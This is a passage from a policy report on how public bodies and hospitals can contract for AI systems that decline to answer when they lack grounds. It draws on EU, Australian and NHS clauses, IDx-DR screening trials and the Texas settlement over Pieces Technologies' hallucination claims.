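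### Accuracy, with the level left blank

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public body attaches to its main contract. "High-risk" is the EU's legal category for AI in sensitive areas such as welfare and policing, and a lighter version of the clauses covers other AI. The clauses are non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. They require an "appropriate level of accuracy" and refer to Annex G for the figures, but the annex contains only an instruction to the buyer: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

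A buyer in a hurry might set the minimum at 90%. Of the two vendors who ran their systems on 10,000 questions, A would qualify with 92% and B would be excluded with 82%, although B made only a third as many mistakes. B would have no other term to rely on, because the clauses don't mention uncertainty or declining to answer.

A more helpful clause requires the supplier to test the system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The clauses don't define that phrase, but it is broad enough to cover a limit such as "answers at most 5% of canary questions". A buyer could write the benefits office's three service levels into Annex G and state that they are also the metrics for this test.

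Much of this language follows the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, with its metrics, in the instructions for use. It sets no general accuracy threshold and does not require systems to abstain. The instructions must also describe the system's limits and any known circumstances that may lower its accuracy. A vendor might therefore have to disclose that its assistant guesses when the rulebook has no answer. But a caseworker would see that warning only if she read the instructions, as with the US Energy Department's "documented limitations".

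These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, including assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The model clauses bind the supplier from delivery, so a buyer who uses them now can get these disclosures before the law requires them.

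The Australian government's contract terms come closer to addressing abstention. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) released its *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* in October 2025, building on model clauses from earlier that year. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, describes those clauses as optional and meant to be tailored.

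The template has one set of AI clauses for off-the-shelf products and another for products that the seller configures or builds. The second set requires the seller's testing to ensure that the system is fit for its intended use, and optional wording adds "including identifying hallucinations or model drift". In a drafting note, the agency also suggests that buyers ask for details of "error rates, accuracy and reliability". The seller may therefore have to test for hallucinations, but the buyer still has to decide how many are acceptable.

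Sellers must also test in line with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard*. Under one of its criteria, agencies should verify that "metrics are accurately reflected when the AI system does not have enough information." The wording is clumsy, but a buyer could cite it to justify including canary questions, because a score based only on answerable questions can't pass that check. Another criterion, which is mandatory, requires agencies to define the conditions that trigger a transfer of control to a person. These two criteria are the closest the Australian documents come to requiring abstention. Both are written for agencies, so a buyer should restate them as the seller's duties in its own specification.

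One of the template's suggestions works against abstention. As an example, the agency says buyers could require a system to "provide multiple outputs for users so they can select" the most accurate. Asked about the driveway, such an assistant might give the caseworker two guesses to choose between, one that counts the money as income and another that exempts it.

Another term could cause the opposite problem by encouraging systems to decline too often. An optional clause requires the vendor to notify the buyer immediately if the system is "producing incorrect or harmful AI Outputs", and a further option requires the vendor to stop the system as well. Read literally, that further option would shut down assistant C five times in 100 questions, so a vendor who signed it would have good reason to make the system decline almost everything. The buyer could avoid this by applying the duty only above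 a limit, such as the 6% ceiling on wrong answers.

### Leaving the doubt to the caseworker

The European and Australian clauses cover human oversight in more detail than the system's own restraint. Both require the vendor to help the buyer's staff understand the system's limits and disregard its output when they see fit, although this is optional for off-the-shelf products in Australia. The European clauses also require measures that keep staff aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

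Staff can do this only if they can tell the doubtful answers from the rest. Assistant A gave 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, all equally fluent. A caseworker who knows that the assistant is sometimes wrong must check all 100 or trust all 100. British legal advice has a similar gap. Mondaq's *Procuring Trust*, a commentary on public-sector contracts, recommends agreeing how to test accuracy and what the supplier will report, then giving staff guidance on when to verify outputs. That guidance would be much easier to write for an assistant that abstains, since the answers it gives would need less checking.

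Canada's Treasury Board *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four impact levels. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, and the system may decide alone at the lower two. This protects people in serious cases. But the requirement doesn't depend on how sure the system is about a given case, so a routine question with no answer in the rulebook could still get an automated reply.

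The Digital Transformation Agency has planned a hand-off rule for its own use of AI. Pollock reports that the agency wants AI to help score companies that apply to join its supplier panels. A human evaluator also scores every application. If the two scores differ significantly, or the case study is rated unacceptable, the agency discards the AI's score and a second person reviews the application. The rule doesn't depend on the AI to flag its own uncertainty, but it requires a human to review every case, which would defeat the purpose of an assistant for caseworkers. The office could instead compare human and AI results on a sample of cases to find where its assistant should have declined to answer.

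### Tests and remedies

Of these documents, the Australian template gives buyers the strongest testing rights. Its optional acceptance clause lets the buyer write its own test plan and run the system live before accepting it. The benefits office could send its canaries during this live test.

The government's default period for the live test is 45 days. But a product counts as accepted if the buyer gives no notice of the result within a set period, which is 20 business days by default. A buyer who copied both defaults could accept the assistant by accident before the test had finished. To prevent this, the notice period should start when the test ends.

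Later changes go through the same acceptance tests, and the seller must give at least 90 days' notice of them and describe any effect on performance. These changes include retraining the model and "tuning of AI Model or AI System parameters", which should cover lowering a confidence threshold. The seller may struggle to give 90 days' notice when the change comes from the model developer. For example, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice of Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement, so an integrator who learned of it from that notice would have been about a month too late to meet the requirement.

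If a change "materially diminished or reduced the functionality" of the service or made it unfit for purpose, the buyer can demand a plan to fix it and eventually terminate the contract. As with OpenAI's promise of notice, a change that makes the system guess more often might not count as reduced functionality. The fitness test is therefore safer for the buyer, but only if the contract lists abstaining when the rulebook has no answer as part of the purpose. For configured products, another optional clause requires the seller to keep earlier versions and restore one on request.

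The template also deals with two weaknesses in vendors' standard terms. Service credits fall outside the liability cap, and the buyer can claim further damages on top of them. Click-through terms that the seller tries to impose on users have no effect, so an accuracy disclaimer that the buyer never agreed to should not bind the buyer. But that protection applies only between buyer and seller, so the developer's disclaimer would still bind an integrator.

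The European clauses are weaker on testing. Delivery takes place when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions, and the supplier carries out its own conformity assessment. The supplier must test in the buyer's environment on request, but the clauses include no acceptance test run by the buyer, so the main contract has to provide one. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises the official commentary for giving little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of the contract.

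After delivery, the buyer may audit once per calendar year or after a "Substantial Modification". That term excludes changes the supplier planned for in its initial assessment, so a supplier could include adjustments to the confidence threshold in that assessment and later lower the threshold without triggering an extra audit. If an audit finds defects and the supplier misses the deadline for fixing them, the supplier is "in default by operation of law". The consequences of default depend mostly on the main contract. The supplier's indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, so it doesn't cover most losses from wrong answers.

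Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case. This right is worth copying, though the office would want to use it every quarter, not only after something has gone wrong.

| Document | Uncertainty or declining to answer | Error figures | Buyer's right to test | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
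| EU model clauses | Not mentioned | "required levels of accuracy", left to the buyer | Yearly audit; supplier tests on request | Time to fix, then "default by operation of law" |
| EU AI Act | No duty to decline; vendor describes limits | Vendor declares accuracy and metrics | None | Regulators can fine the vendor |
| Australian template and standard | Check metrics when the system "does not have enough information" | "error rates, accuracy and reliability", if the buyer asks | Acceptance tests, repeated after changes | Service credits, repair plan, termination |
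| Canadian directive | Human decision required by impact level, not by doubt | No set limit | Access for audits, investigations and court cases | Falls on the department, unless the contract adds a remedy |

Two other documents contain less that a buyer could copy. The UK Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017 (2025) mainly concerns suppliers who use AI to write bids or deliver services. The Government Digital Service's quality criteria for GOV.UK Chat would be a better British source for a specification. IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard from a professional engineering body, covers the stages of a purchase, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. A buyer could add canary questions when evaluating products, but would have to set the limits itself.

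### What vendors disclose when asked

All of these approaches depend partly on vendors describing their own systems. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, most of them state and local. The coalition's AI FactSheet asks vendors 23 open-ended questions, including how they measure performance and under what conditions the system performs poorly. Completing a FactSheet is voluntary, but vendors must do it to join the coalition. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry.

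*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets receiving the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data.

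The performance question is the most relevant to abstention, and 21 of the 39 FactSheets reported no results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric but gave no number. Other FactSheets gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset. Several vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, including a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

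Even the vendor that reported 90% accuracy told buyers very little. Its system may have answered 100 questions and got 90 right, or answered 50 and got 45 right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4 and an abstention scores 0, the first result is worth 50 points and the second 25.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors often treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. They also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests. One vendor wouldn't describe its methods because "that's our edge." Many had built their products on another company's model and couldn't see how the developer had trained it. Some buyers showed little interest in technical detail, and others lacked the expertise to interpret it.

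Kuehnert and colleagues don't conclude that vendors acted in bad faith. One agency got a franker, if imperfect, answer because the vendor trusted that the question wasn't a trap. They recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation, and then adding independent audits, pilots or system tests. The researchers worked closely with the coalition and studied vendors who had chosen to take part, so vendors outside the coalition may well disclose less.

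The study didn't examine abstention separately, but the same incentives would probably make vendors reluctant to report it. On a public registry, "declines 22% of questions" looks worse than "90% accurate", even if 18 of every 22 refusals were correct. A vendor that reported its abstention rate honestly could lose customers before anyone compared its mistakes with those of other vendors.

### Turning a disclosure into a promise

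A clause that only requires a vendor to describe its system's limits therefore tends to produce vague answers. The benefits office should instead ask how many test questions had an answer in the documents, how many didn't, and how many of each kind the system answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. These counts reveal much less to a competitor than the vendor's instructions or training methods would. An integrator also can't use the model developer as an excuse for not providing them, because anyone with access to the finished product can run the test.

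Asking vendors for numbers can make matters worse if nobody checks them, because awarding points for a low rate of answered canaries favours the most optimistic vendor. The office can prevent this by writing the winner's figure into the contract as a warranty. If the winner promised to answer at most 5% of canaries and then answered 13 of the office's 153, that would be enough to show a breach, and the office could deduct money from the fee. A vendor who states too low a rate therefore risks a deduction, while one who states too high a rate loses points in the bidding.

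The contract should also limit when disclosing a weakness exempts a vendor from a penalty. If a general warning such as "the system may make mistakes" were enough, every vendor would include one. A specific disclosure is more useful. For example, a vendor who discloses that its assistant handles seasonal income badly should configure it to pass those questions to the policy unit, and the office can test whether it does.

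New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, is a good model for specifying a metric and who must measure it. The law requires employers who use such a tool to have a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Kuehnert and colleagues contrast this explicit metric with open-ended questions and suggest that researchers study how vendors respond to it.

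The benefits office could use a similar ratio for abstention. In the earlier sample of answerable questions, the assistant answered 22 of the 32 about seasonal farm workers (69%) and 274 of the other 288 (95%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.72, which would be a reason to investigate. But a vendor could raise it to 1 by making the assistant guess more often on questions about farm workers, so the auditor would also have to report the share of wrong answers for each group.

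## How do health-care buyers contract for software that may give no result?

Public buyers' model terms mostly let each buyer decide when a system should decline to give a result. Makers of diagnostic software had to settle that question early, because nobody can diagnose eye disease from a blurred photograph. The AI system IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. When it can't grade a patient's pictures, it returns "insufficient image quality". In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images.

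### Counting the patients who got no result

The FDA based its decision partly on a trial in ten primary care offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's results with those of expert graders, who worked from wider and better photographs. The offices' own staff took the system's photographs after four hours of training. The system had to detect more-than-mild retinopathy, the stage at which guidelines recommend a specialist's evaluation.

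Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flagged, was 87.2%. Its specificity, the share of the other patients that it cleared, was 90.7%. It graded 819 of 852 patients, or 96.1%. All three figures beat the targets that the researchers had set in advance. (The researchers' affiliations include IDx, the company that makes the system.)

Sensitivity and specificity exclude the 33 patients the system couldn't grade, ten of whom had the disease. The raw counts show that these patients' effect on accuracy depends on what the clinic does with them.

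| What the clinic does with the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the count | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Sends them home as healthy | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
| Refers them all to an eye specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

The published figures come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the first row. If staff treat "no result" as a negative result, sensitivity falls below the trial's 85% target. If they refer every patient without a result, the ten with the disease get an examination, but so do 23 who didn't need one. A contract that quotes a sensitivity should therefore state what staff will do with ungradable patients. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, but that covers 40 other patients, for whom the expert graders had no complete result.

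IDx-DR uses one algorithm to check the pictures and another to make the diagnosis. The first reports whether the problem is the area photographed or the image quality, much like the reason codes in the benefits office's log. Once the pictures pass, the system always gives a diagnosis. It missed 25 patients with the disease and raised 65 false alarms, all from pictures it had accepted. A buyer who also wants it to decline borderline cases would have to ask for a confidence threshold, because a limit on ungradable pictures wouldn't measure uncertainty in the diagnosis.

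### The same system in a German hospital

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, report much lower coverage. The system graded only 63.4% of 875 patients tested at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. Staff couldn't get pictures for 10.5%, and the system rejected the pictures for the other 26.1%.

The system sorted patients into four levels of severity. Its grade exactly matched an ophthalmologist's examination for 54.2% of the patients it graded, but for only 34.2% of all patients examined, including those it did not grade. An exact match on four levels is a strict measure, and the system erred mostly on the side of caution, rating the disease too severe in 41.0% of graded patients and too mild in 4.8%. Only one doctor examined each patient, so some of the apparent overestimates may have been cases where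 the doctor missed disease.

Patients without a grade were older, averaging 61 if the system rejected their pictures and 64 if they had none, compared with 46 for patients with a grade. Staff failed to get a full set of pictures for 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye. The system's sensitivity to severe disease was 94.4%, but that figure leaves out many of the people who most needed a diagnosis.

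Much of the gap between the two studies may come from how staff took the pictures. The German team used no eye drops to widen the pupils and allowed no retakes after the system rejected a set. In the American trial, staff could use drops and retake pictures, and some patients needed five retakes. Only 64.7% of the American patients got a result on the first attempt without drops, which is close to the German share. The 96.1% figure therefore depends on the procedure as well as the software. If a vendor promises that rate in a contract, the contract should also state how many retakes it assumes and whether staff will use drops.

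Pupil-widening drops would probably have raised the German figure, because the system could grade only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres. The researchers avoided drops because they can trigger acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure, in patients at risk. But they also cite a study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people, so a hospital might reasonably accept the risk if it has a doctor available to treat it.

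Clinics in Thailand have used deep learning, the type of AI behind most image recognition, for the same disease. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of the clinics. They found that social and environmental conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A vendor's laboratory tests would probably miss these conditions.

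A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients in a national screening programme. As a safeguard, regional specialists also read every image. The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. A buyer should ask for a separate count for each reason. Patients with eye disease need treatment, while a large number of ungradable images may mean that the clinic needs a better camera or more training. Patients with ungradable images may also have to travel to a specialist, and neither the clinic's budget nor the vendor's includes that cost.

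### Who does the work when the system declines

The clinic's total referrals matter more to its specialists than the number of patients without a result. For both studies, the table uses the American trial's definition of a positive result, which is disease that is more than mild.

| | American trial | German hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No result | 33 (4%) | 320 (37%) |
| Positive result | 238 (28%) | 152 (17%) |
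| Cleared | 581 (68%) | 403 (46%) |
| Patients a specialist has to see | 271 (32%) | 472 (54%) |

In the German hospital, which an ophthalmologist visits only once a week, more than two-thirds of those referrals would be for patients without a result. If the hospital also referred patients with mild disease, a specialist would have to see 646 of the 875 patients, and the software would spare only about a quarter of them an examination. Some of the 646 would be false alarms, because 30.5% of the patients with no retinopathy received some kind of positive result.

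Suppose the visiting ophthalmologist can see 40 patients for every 100 screened. Everyone gets an appointment at the American rates, but 14 patients in every 100 have to wait at the German rates, and the manager may be tempted to ask the vendor to make the software accept worse pictures. That would shorten the queue by replacing missing results with unreliable ones. Retaking more pictures would also shorten it, with less risk, but would take up the nurses' time.

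Referral also helps only if the doctor is likely to be right. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease when they examined the eye through a lens. At those rates, the specialists would have found between three and seven of the ten diseased patients whom IDx-DR couldn't grade. The trial's sensitivity would then have been between 85% and 87%, instead of the 88.0% in the last row of the first table. The comparison makes the product look better, and Abràmoff and colleagues had reason to make it, but a buyer should still not assume that every referral ends in a correct diagnosis.

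If each of these examinations cost $120, a made-up figure, examining the patients without a result would cost about $4,700 per 1,000 screened at the American rate and about $44,000 at the German one. Unless the contract says otherwise, the hospital, its patients or their insurers will bear that cost, which is the $c$ in the payment formula. Paying the vendor only for completed results would encourage it to grade bad pictures, just as a fee per resolution encourages guessing.

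In the German data, ophthalmologists looked at the same pictures and judged that 5.1% were readable even though the system had rejected them. These came from about 40 patients, or roughly one in six of those it rejected. In another 2.8%, about 22 patients, the system gave a grade although the doctors considered the pictures unreadable. A contract could divide the cost more fairly by making the vendor pay for an examination when specialists can read the rejected picture, and the hospital pay when they can't. The vendor should also owe a deduction for each grade based on an unreadable picture, because otherwise it could avoid paying for examinations by accepting every picture.

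Doctors will sometimes disagree about whether a picture is readable, so two should judge each one without seeing the system's output. A random sample of rejected and accepted pictures would be enough to set the quarterly payment.

### The advertised error rate at Pieces Technologies

Software that writes text usually has no output like "insufficient image quality". It produces a document whether or not it has enough information, so buyers have relied mainly on vendors' claims about how rarely it makes things up.

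Texas investigated one such claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment and drafted clinical notes in their records. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

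The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement on September 18, 2024. According to his office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), the state's investigation found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The state alleged a violation of its deceptive trade practices law but published no error rate of its own, so hospitals still didn't know how often the tool was wrong.

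The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise that a company makes to a regulator, here with a court's approval. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, dates the court filing to late August 2024 and says that the company's duties run through 2029. Pieces agreed to:

- explain, whenever it advertises a measure of its output, what the measure means and how the company calculates it
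- stop making false or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, testing or monitoring
- tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limits, harmful uses and misuses, and about the types of data and models it trained its products on
- answer the state's written requests for information within 30 days

Law firms disagree about whether the Texas Attorney General's settlement with Pieces, a health-care AI company, requires an independent auditor. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) states that Pieces can hire one instead of disclosing its definitions and methods, if the auditor's findings support the advertising. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) presents the auditor as a requirement. If WilmerHale is right, a hospital might see an auditor's approval without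 learning how the company defined a severe error.

Pieces paid no penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World. The company denied wrongdoing. In The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products." It also argued that it had used an independently developed system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk because the industry has no standard one. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025 and used its note-taking technology in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

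The company's point about standards is fair, and it makes definitions more important. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. If its severe-error rate of 1 per 100,000 applied to each summary, fewer than 54 contained a severe error. If it applied to each sentence, and a summary had 20 sentences, the number could be as high as 1,080. The word "severe" matters just as much, because the rate doesn't limit the number of lesser mistakes.

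No single hospital could have checked the claim. To support it at 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error. At five minutes each, that would take one person working full time more than 12 years. A hospital is better off with a limit of 1%, which is far less impressive in an advertisement but can be tested. As with canary questions, 299 summaries with no severe error are enough to support that limit at the same confidence.

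The settlement gave the hospitals no refund and set no maximum error rate. But a hospital can put each figure in its own contract, along with the settlement's duty to explain it.

### What abstention looks like in a clinical note

A low hallucination rate can also hide omissions. Suppose a patient tells her doctor the dose of a blood-pressure tablet, but a slamming door drowns out the number. A note-taking assistant could guess a plausible dose, abstain by writing "dose not heard, please check", or leave the tablet out of the note.

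Omissions are the hardest case for a contract to handle because they contain no false statement and so don't raise the hallucination rate. The note also looks complete, so nobody knows to ask the patient again. A vendor that promised only a low hallucination rate could meet it by dropping every doubtful fact. The contract should therefore count unmarked omissions as errors and marked gaps as abstentions.

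Marked gaps also take up doctors' time. If an assistant adds four needless queries to each note, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day and spends 15 seconds on each query loses 25 minutes a day. Doctors who see that many queries will probably start clearing them without reading them. Like the benefits office, the hospital needs a limit on needless queries as well as on guesses.

Predictive alerts have a similar problem. A tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, gives no alert when a patient's risk is low, but it may also give none when the blood tests it needs are missing. A nurse can't tell these cases apart unless the screen shows "not enough data", so the hospital should require a separate message for missing data.

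### What buying guides and certification rules ask for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is the most detailed official guide to buying ambient scribes, which are tools that listen to a consultation and write it up. It tells health organisations to ask suppliers for evidence on "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions", and to define their own measures of accuracy and reliability. Asking about omissions improves on the measure that Pieces advertised.

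It also warns that a tool may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, and that accents, dialects and speech disorders can affect accuracy. It says hospitals should collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. This advice would help a buyer measure abstention, but the guidance sets no maximum error rate, no test of whether a tool marks speech it missed, and no remedy if it doesn't. It suggests a number for only one service level, availability, with 99.9% as the example, and a scribe could meet that target even if it invented a dose in every note.

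Clinicians have to review and approve each note before anyone acts on it. This protects patients if the review is careful, but NHS England lists overreliance on the tool as a risk. The clinician also does this extra work whether the assistant guesses a detail, omits it or asks about it. If a mistake gets through, the hospital may owe the patient compensation even when the supplier was at fault, because the hospital keeps its duty of care. The hospital can still sue the supplier, and the guidance advises setting out each side's liability clearly in the contract. A vendor that neither does the checking nor pays for mistakes has little financial reason to make its product mark gaps.

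English hospitals can also consult a national registry of scribe suppliers. According to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's commentary, NHS England launched it alongside the third version of the guidance, dated July 29, 2026. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so a listing doesn't prove that anyone has tested for marked gaps. Suppliers must also explain how they monitor performance, and a buyer can ask about marked gaps when reviewing that explanation.

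In the United States, buyers of decision-support tools are about to lose a source of information about how those tools were built and tested. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, its known limits, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

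ONC's final rule of October 26, 2026 ends that requirement by eliminating these "model cards" for AI, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC's summary of the proposed rule shows that the agency planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version removes 14 and revises seven, but it still eliminates the model cards. According to the text of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of it takes effect 60 days after publication, around December 27, and a few provisions follow on January 1. The disclosure rule therefore still applies in early December, but a hospital that signs a contract now shouldn't count on it lasting.

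ONC justifies the cuts by saying they will lower costs and burdens for developers and health-care providers. The cuts may make little difference to abstention, because under the old rule a developer could describe a tool's performance without stating how often it gave no result, much as the sensitivity of IDx-DR leaves out ungradable patients. But the old rule gave every hospital the same information without a negotiation. Without it, a large hospital group can still write the 31 items into its contract and add the no-result rate, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor chooses to publish.

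### Testing on the hospital's own patients

A hospital can get better evidence from its own patients than from any of these documents. It should test a screening tool with its own camera, nurses and retake rules, record whether each patient has no picture, a rejected picture or a grade, and include every patient in the results. If 20 of the first 200 patients have no result, the true share is probably between 6% and 15%. That range is narrow enough to tell whether the clinic resembles the American trial or the German hospital, and how many specialist appointments it will need.

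To test an AI scribe, testers can act out scripted consultations and cover one fact in each with noise. The scribe should mark a gap where that fact belongs. Testers should then record the same script without the noise, and if the scribe still marks a gap, the query is needless. The speakers should include people with local accents and people with speech disorders, and the results should show guesses, omissions and needless queries for each group. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months if suppliers still meet its compliance rules, and four months is long enough to run the scripts and audit real notes.

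The hospital also has to decide when to test, since staff improve with practice. In Karlsburg, one nurse failed to get pictures of 15.8% of her patients and another failed with 3.3%. Hunfeld and colleagues report that a medical student's rejected pictures fell from 46.9% on the first day to none on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days. These are small numbers from a single trainee, but they suggest that a first-day test would be unfair to the vendor. A fourth-day test could be too generous if the hospital often changes staff.

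## What would a warranted-refusal requirement say, and is it workable?

NHS England's guidance tells hospitals to ask suppliers about errors and omissions, and GSA's clause tells contractors to acknowledge uncertainty. Neither requires a system to abstain when it lacks grounds for an answer, or protects the vendor when the system abstains. A warranted-refusal requirement would list when abstaining is correct, oblige the system to abstain in those cases, and rule out penalising the vendor for it.

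A buyer could assemble most of the requirement from the closest published proposals, though none of them uses the term "warranted refusal" or binds a vendor on its own.

### The closest proposals

Ravikumar wants benchmark designers to score right, wrong and abstained responses separately, report how often each model abstains on each type of problem, and include problems on which abstaining is correct. To show the effect, Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth when a point was deducted for each mistake, just behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had declined three-quarters of the questions. A system that declined everything would have beaten all eight at that penalty, so Ravikumar recommends publishing scores at a range of penalties. Benchmark designers are free to ignore these recommendations, and vendors have to follow them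 only if a buyer writes them into a contract.

Kalai and colleagues also address their proposal for stated penalties to benchmark designers, and they acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Training a model to follow a stated confidence target is difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for doing so and notes that an earlier method failed to make a model behave differently at different targets.

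Two papers on legal decisions treat declining to decide as a duty. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, studied unemployment-benefit claims with Colorado's labour department. They call abstention "a procedural requirement" in such cases, because an official who lacks a decisive fact has to find it. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, argue that a system has an ethical obligation to report when the law doesn't settle a question. Their example is three overlapping treaties on marine biodiversity. A buyer could cite either paper, but neither creates a legal duty.

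The nearest legal duty comes from ordinary negligence law. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, thinks the developer of a narrow tool may owe a duty of care over errors it knew, or should have known, were likely, harmful and hard for users to detect. A fluent answer with no basis in the rulebook fits that description fairly well. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe such a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) notes that the taskforce also concluded that the law needs no reform, so it isn't proposing a new duty to abstain.

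The strictest rule comes from *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for company software. Under it, a system that lacks a required piece of evidence may only abstain or pass the case to a person, and must name the missing item. The paper's "contracts" are technical specifications, but a buyer could attach one to a legal agreement.

Clause banks offer ready-made legal wording. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, lists several, including the EU and Australian clauses and the Society for Computers and Law's *AI Clauses Project* (2023). The latter gives one version of each clause that favours the supplier and another that favours the customer. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes contract terms on when a city may pause a system or restore an earlier version. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) suggests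 turning requirements about how staff and AI work together into clauses, bid criteria and acceptance tests. All of these terms are voluntary until both sides sign a contract that includes them.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration for the benefits office, and its numbers are examples.

| Subject | Illustrative wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A warranted refusal is a reply that gives no answer, on a ground listed here, and tells the caseworker which ground applies. | This rules out hedged guesses. |
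| Grounds | The rulebook has no rule on the point; its rules conflict or allow two readings; or the question omits a fact that the rule depends on. | Policy officers can check all of these without knowing how the model works. |
| Notice to the user | The reply must name any missing fact and show the nearest relevant passage. | The caseworker then knows whether to ask the client or the policy unit. |
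| Hand-off | If the caseworker asks, the assistant sends the question to the policy unit, which answers within two working days. | Automatic hand-offs would fill the unit's queue with questions that the client could settle. |
| Coverage floor | The assistant must answer at least 90% of sampled questions that the rulebook answers. | The vendor shouldn't pay for gaps in the office's rulebook. |
| Error ceiling | The assistant may answer at most 5% of questions to which a listed ground applies, and at most 6% of its other answers may be wrong. | With a single limit, a vendor could offset guesses with easy answers. |
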